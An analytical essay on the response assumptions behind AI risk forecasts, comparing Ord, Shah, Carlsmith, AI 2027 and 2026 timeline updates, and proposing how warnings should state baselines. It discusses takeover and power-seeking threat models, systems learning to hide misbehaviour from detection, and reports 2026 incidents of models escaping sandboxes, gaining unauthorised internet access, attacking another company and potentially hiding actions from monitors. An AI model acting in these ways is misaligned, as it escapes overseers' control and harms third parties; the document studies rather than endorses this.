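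Outsiders cannot rerun a model that nobody has published or kept, and a modeller who rebuilds it from memory may unconsciously correct its mistakes. According to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, Report 9 did not include the precise algorithm. Rice and colleagues note that the original code had not been released either, so they used CovidSim, which the Imperial team had rebuilt with outside help, and reproduced Report 9's main results closely but not exactly. Another group, which tested how CovidSim's results change with its inputs, says in CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* that the work was possible only because the Imperial team had opened its code, and that some other models used in government briefings were not open.

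A projection is hardest to check when nobody measured the response. If 50,000 people die, the response might have prevented 90% of 500,000 deaths or half of 100,000, and we can't tell which from the death toll alone. The Hub's early scenarios made assumptions about distancing, masks and similar measures, but Howerton and colleagues found no data on compliance and effectiveness detailed enough to check those assumptions. They could check the assumptions about vaccination because officials had counted the doses.

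## What published AI risk warnings assume

To check a warning about artificial intelligence against events, you have to know what it assumed people would do. Several of the best-known warnings include a sentence about this, but it is easy to miss when somebody quotes only the number.

### Ord: a forecast that expects people to act

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance of one from "unaligned artificial intelligence". He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover.

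Ord's estimates are expected-response forecasts. He describes them as his best guesses "taking our responses into account", including "the possibility that we get our act together". If he had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying where they are today, the estimates would have been "substantially higher". He thinks those higher figures would have misled readers by overstating the actual chance of a catastrophe.

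He also roughly estimates how much the response matters. He writes that humanity was heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and that he expects people to remove one of them in time. With six chambers, this means he expects the response to halve the risk on average, from one in three to one in six.

The two bullets cover all existential risks together, and Ord gives no such comparison for AI alone. He explained his 10% estimate for AI in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they lose control of the future if they do. Either number could include the expected response. Suppose the risk from AI under business as usual were 20%. People could halve it by making the systems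 safer, which would cut the second number from 40% to 20%, or by building less, which would cut the first from 100% to 50%. These are very different policies, but both are consistent with Ord's 10%.

Ord writes in the caption to his table of estimates that each figure could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even this range is too narrow. The post also points out that Ord doesn't say exactly which AI catastrophes he is counting. He concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. A response that prevents one of these might do nothing about the others.

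Ord's estimate already includes the response he expects, so it shouldn't fall just because governments respond about as well as he predicted. It should fall if they do better, and it could also fall if the danger turns out to have been smaller all along. Ord separates these two reasons in a later update on the risks in his book, using climate change as an example. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive than people had feared showed that the risk was already lower.

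### Shah: everyone responds except one group

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley working on AI safety. According to the summary in the group's *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and many of them worked on AI safety.

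This condition leaves out only one group's extra work. Shah expected ordinary AI researchers to notice dangerous behaviour and fix its cause instead of patching over it. He also expected companies to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He gave the example of fairness, where someone noticed that AI systems were unfair and a great deal of research followed, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. His 90% is therefore closest to the regulators' "no action" baseline, which leaves out a single action and forecasts everything else.

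Most of his optimism depended on gradual progress, which would give people time to correct mistakes. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, people would have the same good intentions but no time to act on them, and he said he would then put the chance of doom at something like 70%, perhaps more.

Shah gave a 90% chance of safety without any additional work by longtermists, which leaves a 10% risk. Ord also put the risk from AI at 10%, but his estimate takes into account the safety work he expects. If the additional work helps at all, Shah was more optimistic than Ord. The two figures also cover different harms. Shah considered only AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so his figure excludes misuse, for example.

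Shah's number was also rough. He first answered "80 to 90%", and later wrote that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. The interviewer had asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". The published summary is about avoiding extinction, which is a narrower outcome, because things could still go badly if humanity survived.

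Shah's condition would be hard to apply today. He now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. If his team fixes a flaw in one of the company's models, the fix could count as either the correction he expected from ordinary AI researchers or the extra intervention he left out.

In the introduction to a 2026 interview with Shah, Wiblin writes that most people working on AI safety expect the goals of AI systems to differ disastrously from those of humans unless people make "a massive effort" to prevent it. Someone can agree and still think a catastrophe is unlikely, because they expect that effort to be made.

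### Carlsmith: correction as a separate step

Carlsmith (2021) explains his estimate in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimates a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people. He divides the argument into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

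| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
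| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%.

Much of the response comes between the fourth and fifth claims, under the heading "Correction". By then AI systems have done enormous damage, and the question is whether people can stop them. Carlsmith thinks people might well succeed, but it isn't guaranteed. Some corrections are easy, such as shutting down a system after a laboratory notices it trying to open a Bitcoin wallet. But it could be very difficult to get rid of a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

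If the fifth claim were certain instead of 40% likely, the total would be about 13%, or 2.5 times Carlsmith's estimate. The no-action figure, which assumes no human correction, is somewhere between 5% and 13%, because the power-seeking could still stop if the systems aren't capable enough or get in each other's way. People also respond before the fifth step, for instance by testing systems before using them, which affects the fourth claim.

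One hope is that early, weaker systems will misbehave in obvious ways and alert people in time. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and gives three reasons not to rely on them:

- People may see the problem and still fail to solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect.
- More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Incidents could become rarer even if the systems are no safer, and people could conclude that they have fixed the problem.
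- Some developers may carry on anyway, for profit or power or because they think the risk is low. Their progress puts pressure on the cautious ones.

He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

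In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. He didn't say in his short note which of the six probabilities had changed, so readers can't tell whether he had lost confidence in correction or had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: only if somebody builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, put the condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The book's claim has a second condition, that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques".

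In the book, the only response that works is not building the system. In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares give correction almost no chance once a superintelligence exists. But they don't say that one is certain to be built, and they want governments to prevent it. A reader who wants a forecast has to add the probability that somebody builds one with today's methods. Someone who fully accepts that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone would put the risk at about 70% if they saw a 30% chance that governments prevent it from being built, and at about 10%, the same as Ord's figure, if they saw a 90% chance.

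### AI 2027: one story, two responses

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which diverge when a committee has to decide whether to keep using a powerful system that may be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, the committee switches to systems that are easier to monitor, and humans keep control.

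AI 2027 describes two possible responses to the same evidence, and the outcome depends on which one people choose, so it doesn't assume that nobody responds. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

The hopeful ending also involves harm. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the story's co-authors, explains that if people align the AI successfully, power ends up by default with a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. The post says this result could fairly be called "technofeudalism". The slowdown therefore removes nearly all of the story's extinction risk but much less of the risk that a small group rules everyone else.

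The story's dates are early because they follow its authors' most likely single year for superhuman AI, which was 2027 when the story came out. They do not reflect an assumption about policy. The authors' medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of arrival, were later. Kokotajlo's had already moved to 2028, and the others' were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the authors saw roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast. Arrival in 2031 would therefore not show that a response had delayed superhuman AI, since some of the authors expected a date like that anyway.

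In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This gives readers a no-action date and a date with a response, but neither date indicates how likely the governments are to act.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

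The AI Futures Project also regularly forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project described its latest forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible".

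The forecasts moved much further in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%.

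The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a looser condition than the one in August. A company that stops training for two weeks to fix a security flaw is not going as fast as is technically feasible, but few people would call the delay substantial. On its own, the looser condition should have made the forecast date slightly later. The date moved earlier, so the change in wording can't explain the shift.

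Neither condition includes the probability of a slowdown. Suppose a reader thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a slowdown big enough to delay it beyond that year has a 25% chance. The overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. Accounting for a slowdown changes the forecast from "likely" to "less likely than not", even though the reader's view of the technology hasn't changed.

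Forecasters can therefore disagree about AI partly because they make different assumptions about how people will respond. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post responding to the new forecasts, Zvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He gives no condition in that sentence. If his figure allows for a slowdown and theirs doesn't, the two sides may be closer than they seem. He does give a condition for a later date, saying he would be surprised if "we do nothing to slow down" and still have nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. He also says that timelines become longer if AI companies or governments act together to limit progress.

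Zvi reports a starker warning from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Zvi's summary, Christiano predicts that the world is "on pace for very rapid progress very soon", with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. "On pace" suggests that Christiano is predicting what will happen if the world stays on its present course. His call for a pause fits that reading, since a pause would be pointless if it could not change the outcome.

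A forecast's conditions can disappear before journalists see them. The full title of Lifland and colleagues' post reads that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with the words about a slowdown coming later, in brackets. Nine days after the post, the defence news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under the headline claim that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". The headline doesn't mention a slowdown, though its "may" makes it more cautious than the forecasters' title.

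### What survey questions leave to the respondent

The response assumption can be even harder to identify in a survey, because each respondent may make a different one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. On one question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

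The question doesn't tell respondents what to assume about laws or safety work. Someone who takes it literally should give an expected-response forecast, as Ord does. But a respondent used to thinking about what happens "by default" might give a no-action figure, and nobody could tell the two answers apart. If half the respondents did each, the median couldn't be clearly interpreted as either kind of forecast.

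Answers to the survey were also sensitive to wording. A similar question covered the same outcome, but only if it happened because people were unable to control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely, yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Adding a condition about the response to the danger might also change people's answers by more than their beliefs would justify.

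Researchers surveyed about when AI would match humans at every task were told to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". This clearly excludes a world war, but it is less clear whether it excludes an international ban on training large models, since some respondents would consider a ban a disruption and others a success.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and successful forecasters about AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers the round from April and May 2026. The panel estimated how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. The panellists expected a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. They might have come to expect more capable AI, or fewer limits on its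 use. They didn't necessarily expect more harm, because a technology that cures diseases would also rank high on the scale.

### What a model can do, and what its safeguards allow

Developers face the same choice when they report on their own products. When they release a major new model, they often publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. To find out what the model can do, testers may turn off its filters or use a version trained not to refuse requests. They can also test the model as customers will receive it.

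A model's test result without safeguards is a no-action figure in the strict sense, because it leaves out even the protections already in place. The result with safeguards counts them as action already taken. Suppose that a model without safeguards completes a dangerous computer attack in 30% of attempts, and that the safeguards block 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. In the public version, which has the safeguards, 1.5% of attempts succeed. A newspaper that reported 30% as the success rate for customers would overstate it by a factor of 20.

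But the 1.5% figure assumes that the attacker tries only once. If each attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 26% chance of at least one success. Attackers might also learn from their failures how to get around the safeguards, which would raise the chance further, or the developer might notice the repeated attempts and close the account. The figure with safeguards is therefore useful as a forecast only if the card also explains how hard the testers tried to get past them.

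Whether the 30% is realistic depends on who can remove the safeguards. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, outsiders have to break the safeguards or steal the model. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can retrain it to stop refusing, so the figure without safeguards is close to what a determined user will get. Developers need that figure either way to work out how strong the safeguards have to be.

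### The assumptions side by side

The last column shows whether each author states the assumption or leaves readers to work it out.

| Author and date | Claim | Response assumed | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019, interviewed by AI Impacts | About 90% chance that AI doesn't cause extinction by working against people | AI researchers and companies correct problems, but longtermists do nothing extra | Yes |
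| Ord, 2020 | One in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | People make substantial efforts to reduce the risk | Yes |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, later over 10% | People try to correct dangerous systems and may fail | Yes, as part of a separate step |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 | Median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power | Whatever each respondent had in mind | No |
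| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superhuman AI arrives, with two possible endings | A race in one ending and a slowdown in the other | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques | Nobody prevents it | Yes, but with no probability that somebody builds it |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | The American and Chinese governments delay it | Yes |
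| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Dates for AI milestones | None that slows progress | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Yes, but not in the title |
| Christiano, November 2026, as reported by Zvi | Potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | Progress continues on its present course | Only through the words "on pace" |
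| Zvi, November 2026 | Under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Unclear | Not with the number |

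## Which baseline an AI risk warning should state

Ord, Shah and Carlsmith each stated a different assumption about people's response to AI. Anyone writing a new warning has to choose between a no-action figure, a current-policy figure and an expected-response forecast, or publish more than one.

### No action and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended alarming predictions about technology because their purpose is to change what people do. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*. He thought it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. A summary of his *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped to become "a Cassandra in reverse". Unlike Cassandra, who correctly foretold disasters in Greek myth but was not believed, Jonas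 wanted people to believe his predictions and act to prevent them from coming true.

On this view, a warning should describe what happens if nobody acts, because people can still avoid that outcome. A forecast that already assumes they will act doesn't show how much difference acting makes.

A no-action figure also gives readers less reason to rely on one another to act. Suppose ten countries could each cut a 20% risk of an AI disaster by 1.5 percentage points, so that the risk falls to 5% if all of them act. A forecaster who expects them all to act publishes 5%. A minister who reads this may decide that the other nine countries will deal with the problem, and if all ten ministers decide this and do nothing, the risk stays at 20%. Publishing the 20% makes that mistake less likely. But the minister most needs to know the 1.5 points, because that is the difference the country's own action makes.

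Jonas's argument is a good reason to warn people, but it doesn't determine how large the number should be. If a warning is valuable because it prompts action, an author might reason that a larger number would prompt more. So anyone who publishes a no-action figure has to calculate it as accurately as possible, whatever its effect on readers, and state that it assumes no response.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

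The main objection to no-action warnings is that researchers who issue them lose credibility when the harm does not happen. Suppose researchers issue 20 warnings, each about a disaster with a 50% chance of happening if nobody responds. People respond every time and cut the chance to 5%. On average, one disaster happens, and the public remembers 19 warnings about disasters that didn't, even though all 20 figures were correct.

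Tornado warnings are a useful comparison because American forecasters issue many of them and record the outcomes. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about three-quarters of the warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. Most of the earlier studies it reviews, which covered hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, found that false alarms did not make people ignore later warnings. But the economists Simmons and Sutter found that people were more likely to die or be injured in tornadoes in regions with many false alarms.

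Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of severe storms and asked what they had done when the warning came. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take any protective action, and less likely to take shelter. The effect on taking any action was fairly small. If the team measured the false alarm ratio in percentage points, as seems likely from the size of the coefficients, a ten-point increase would lower the share of people who act from, say, 80% to about 77%.

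It is unclear why this happened. Nearly two-thirds of the people interviewed rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Once the team accounted for other factors, a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict how many its residents thought there were. So people seem to have responded less in places with more false alarms without noticing that there were more. Trainor and colleagues believed they had the first direct evidence of a link between actual false alarms and people's response, and urged significant caution in interpreting it.

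They also asked people what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give, which some called a lie. This suggests that many people will forgive a failed prediction if they think the forecaster had good grounds for it. Forecasters who warn about AI can make those grounds easier to judge by publishing them beforehand, along with the warning's conditions, since an explanation given afterwards looks like an excuse.

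The comparison with tornado warnings has limits. Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so if none appears, that is evidence about the forecast's accuracy. When people respond to an AI warning and no disaster follows, the warning may still have been right, because the response may have prevented the disaster. People also hear tornado warnings often and have to act within minutes, whereas most AI warnings concern years or decades.

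Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real dangers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They gave fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover. AI researchers who kept quiet until they were nearly certain would protect their reputations in the same way. The objection therefore seems a better reason to clarify the conditions of a warning than to issue fewer warnings.

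### Current policy: a list that others can check

An author who assumes current policy can list the measures included and give a cut-off date. Readers can then check whether each law exists, whether it applies to the danger and whether it has since been repealed. They may still disagree about how much a law reduces the risk, but they will know which laws the author counted.

The table sorts some of the main AI measures as an energy agency might have done on 2 December 2026.

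| Status | Measure | Where it would probably count |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53, since January 2026; the EU's powers to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026 | Current policies |
| Enacted but not yet in force | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027; Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Current policies, if the authorities are ready to apply it |
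| Formally proposed | The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress | Stated policies |
| Voluntary commitment | The White House accord; companies' safety frameworks | Stated policies, as far as companies have shown how they will keep their promises |
| Indication | The dialogue between the United States and China | A separate case |

The European Commission can evaluate AI models, restrict access to them in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

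New York's law mainly requires companies to disclose information. Developers of the largest models must tell the state about serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that California already has similar rules and that Illinois adds independent audits. California allows 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

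An energy agency might hesitate to include a law in a current-policy baseline before it takes effect. The IEA left the EU's carbon market for transport fuels out of its Current Policies Scenario, although the EU had already adopted the law. New York's RAISE Act has a stronger case for inclusion because the state has opened a registration portal and its attorney general has announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

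In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, a set of promises about internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. Safety frameworks are harder to classify. California already requires frontier developers to publish them, and New York will require large developers to do so from 1 January 2027, but these laws leave much of a framework's content to the company.

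The plans of the United States and China are less definite. In September the White House said a dialogue on "super intelligence" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, both promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). A current-policy figure should leave this dialogue out until it changes anyone's actions.

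The list should include only measures that affect the harm in question. For example, on 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That ban belongs in a projection of image abuse but not in a warning about biological weapons.

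### Measures that exist mainly on paper

A current-policy figure can be too low if its author assumes that every law on the list works as intended. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It is also unclear how much of the danger the law covers. During a test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents their agents had caused, in what Euronews called the first test of enforcement (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

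Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If a court disagrees with the Commission, the law may do little about accidents that happen before release. An author who includes the law's full effect in a baseline is therefore assuming that courts will accept the Commission's interpretation.

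The size of the fines matters too. New York will be able to fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times as much.

The author can allow for weak enforcement by discounting each measure's effect. Suppose the risk is 25% without a law and would fall to 15% if every company obeyed it. If the law achieves only half that reduction, the risk is 20%. The author should publish the discount, because two people can agree that a law is in force and still disagree about whether companies will obey it.

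Outsiders may also struggle to check how the laws are working. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. A warning could include a forecast of how many serious incidents companies will report to the state in 2027, but the public might never learn the actual number.

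Laws and proposals can change quickly. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring public safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. An author who counted every formal proposal in full would have had to remove the Utah bill a month after including it.

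The FRONTIER Act shows that revisions can even reverse a proposal's effect on state laws. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger rules. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Moving a stated-policy baseline's cut-off from 18 November to a few days later would therefore have replaced limits on state laws with a national minimum.

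### Company policies can tighten or loosen

Companies can change their own rules faster than lawmakers can change the law. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A current-policy baseline written a month earlier would have included that pledge.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other computers, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slower pace to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

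OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If an author had set a cut-off of 25 September and assumed that present practice would continue, their projection would have shown OpenAI never training another top model. A pause is temporary even if nobody has announced an end date, so anyone writing a warning should state how long they expect the pause to last.

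OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its security and fix flaws that its own agents had found. Some of these safety measures probably outlasted the pause, but outsiders can't be sure how well they work. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

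If an author holds company policy constant, the resulting figure may be too high or too low, since companies can strengthen or abandon their safeguards. The figure is still a useful reference point because readers know exactly what the author held constant.

### Expected response: how worried to be

Only an expected-response forecast gives the author's estimate of how likely the harm is, all things considered. People need that estimate if they are deciding how worried to be, or if they have to prepare for the harm but can't do much to prevent it.

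Suppose an insurer offers a policy that pays $1 billion if a certain kind of AI disaster happens in the next five years. The risk is 20% if present measures stay as they are and 16% once the insurer allows for likely changes, so the expected payout is $160 million. An insurer that used the current-policy figure would estimate $200 million, charge too much and lose customers to a competitor. If it expected measures to weaken but still used the current-policy figure, it would charge too little. A hospital that used the current-policy figure to plan for an attack on its computers could likewise buy too much protection or too little.

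The main objection is that the forecast depends on political guesses that nobody can verify beforehand. An AI researcher may understand how models behave but be bad at predicting votes. In the elections of November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear nearly a month later what Congress would do with that mandate. An author writing in October would have had to predict both the election result and its consequences.

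If an AI risk warning leaves out the political response and readers treat its figure as a forecast, they will in effect assume that policy stays the same, which is itself a political prediction. Publishing a probability for each kind of response is better, because readers who know more about Congress can then substitute their own.

Uncertainty about the technology may weaken the estimate more than the political guess does. Ord said his figure for AI could easily be three times too high or too low. If technical uncertainty is that large, changing the chance of a new law from 40% to 60% will usually matter much less. The objection to guessing about politics is strongest when people agree about the technology and the outcome depends mainly on whether one government acts.

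### The case for publishing two figures

An author can avoid choosing by publishing both the risk under current policy and the risk with the expected response. The OBR publishes its budget margin with and without the planned rises in fuel duty, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget has proposed two baselines for similar reasons. The current-policy figure gives lawmakers a fixed point for measuring a new proposal, and the expected-response figure shows other readers what the author thinks will happen.

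If an AI risk warning gives both figures, a newspaper can still print only the larger one, but the omission is easier to spot, especially if the author puts both in the same sentence and in the title. There is little evidence on whether readers would understand two figures better than one.

Readers may also underestimate the benefit of acting if they take it to be the gap between the two figures. If the risk is 20% under current policy and 16% with the expected response, the gap is 4 points. But the 16% is an average that includes futures in which governments do nothing or weaken their rules. A strong new law might cut the risk from 20% to 8%, a benefit of 12 points. A warning used to argue for that law should also include the 8% figure.

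A strict no-action figure, which removes even existing safeguards, is less useful as part of the pair because most readers aren't deciding whether to abolish every AI law and company safeguard. It becomes useful when somebody proposes removing safeguards. In 2026, for instance, a draft bill in the US House would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A member of Congress voting on such a freeze would need to know the risk with and without those laws.

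### A vague warning rewritten

Warnings such as "AI could cause a catastrophe within the next few years unless we act" are common. Almost no outcome could show this one to be wrong, because it includes no definition of "catastrophe" or "act" and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The version below is more specific. All its probabilities and the nine-month gap between developers are invented. Its harm threshold comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act, which Bot Mutiny quotes.

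> There is a 20% chance of a catastrophic AI incident between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 if governments and companies add nothing to the safety measures in place on 2 December 2026, and a 16% chance once likely changes are included. A catastrophic AI incident is a single incident, anywhere in the world, to which an AI system materially contributes and which kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The 20% figure counts the EU's enforcement powers and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, each discounted for weak enforcement, as well as voluntary commitments that companies already carry out. It excludes proposed laws and the US–China dialogue. It assumes that laws end on any date written into them, company safeguards with no end date continue, and training pauses end within a month. It also assumes that other companies,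 including those in China, match the leading company's best model within nine months, protect their models as well as they did in 2026, and do not skip safety tests to catch up. The 16% figure allows for new laws, repeals, changes in company policy and a possible race between developers, but not for any effect of this warning.

The full statement is much longer than the vague one, but a journalist could quote its first sentence without losing the main condition. A specialist can use the rest to check or redo the estimate.

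The 16% needs some explanation. Suppose the authors consider three possible responses after the cut-off date. These numbers are invented too.

| What governments and companies do | Probability | Risk of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Add strong new measures | 50% | 8% |
| Keep roughly the present measures | 30% | 20% |
| Weaken their measures or race one another | 20% | 30% |

The forecast is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 30, or 16%. A more pessimistic reader might give strong new measures a 30% chance and weaker ones a 40% chance, which would raise the forecast to 20.4%, slightly above the current-policy figure. An insurer would want to see the 30% in the last row as well as the average, because it would need enough money to survive that case.

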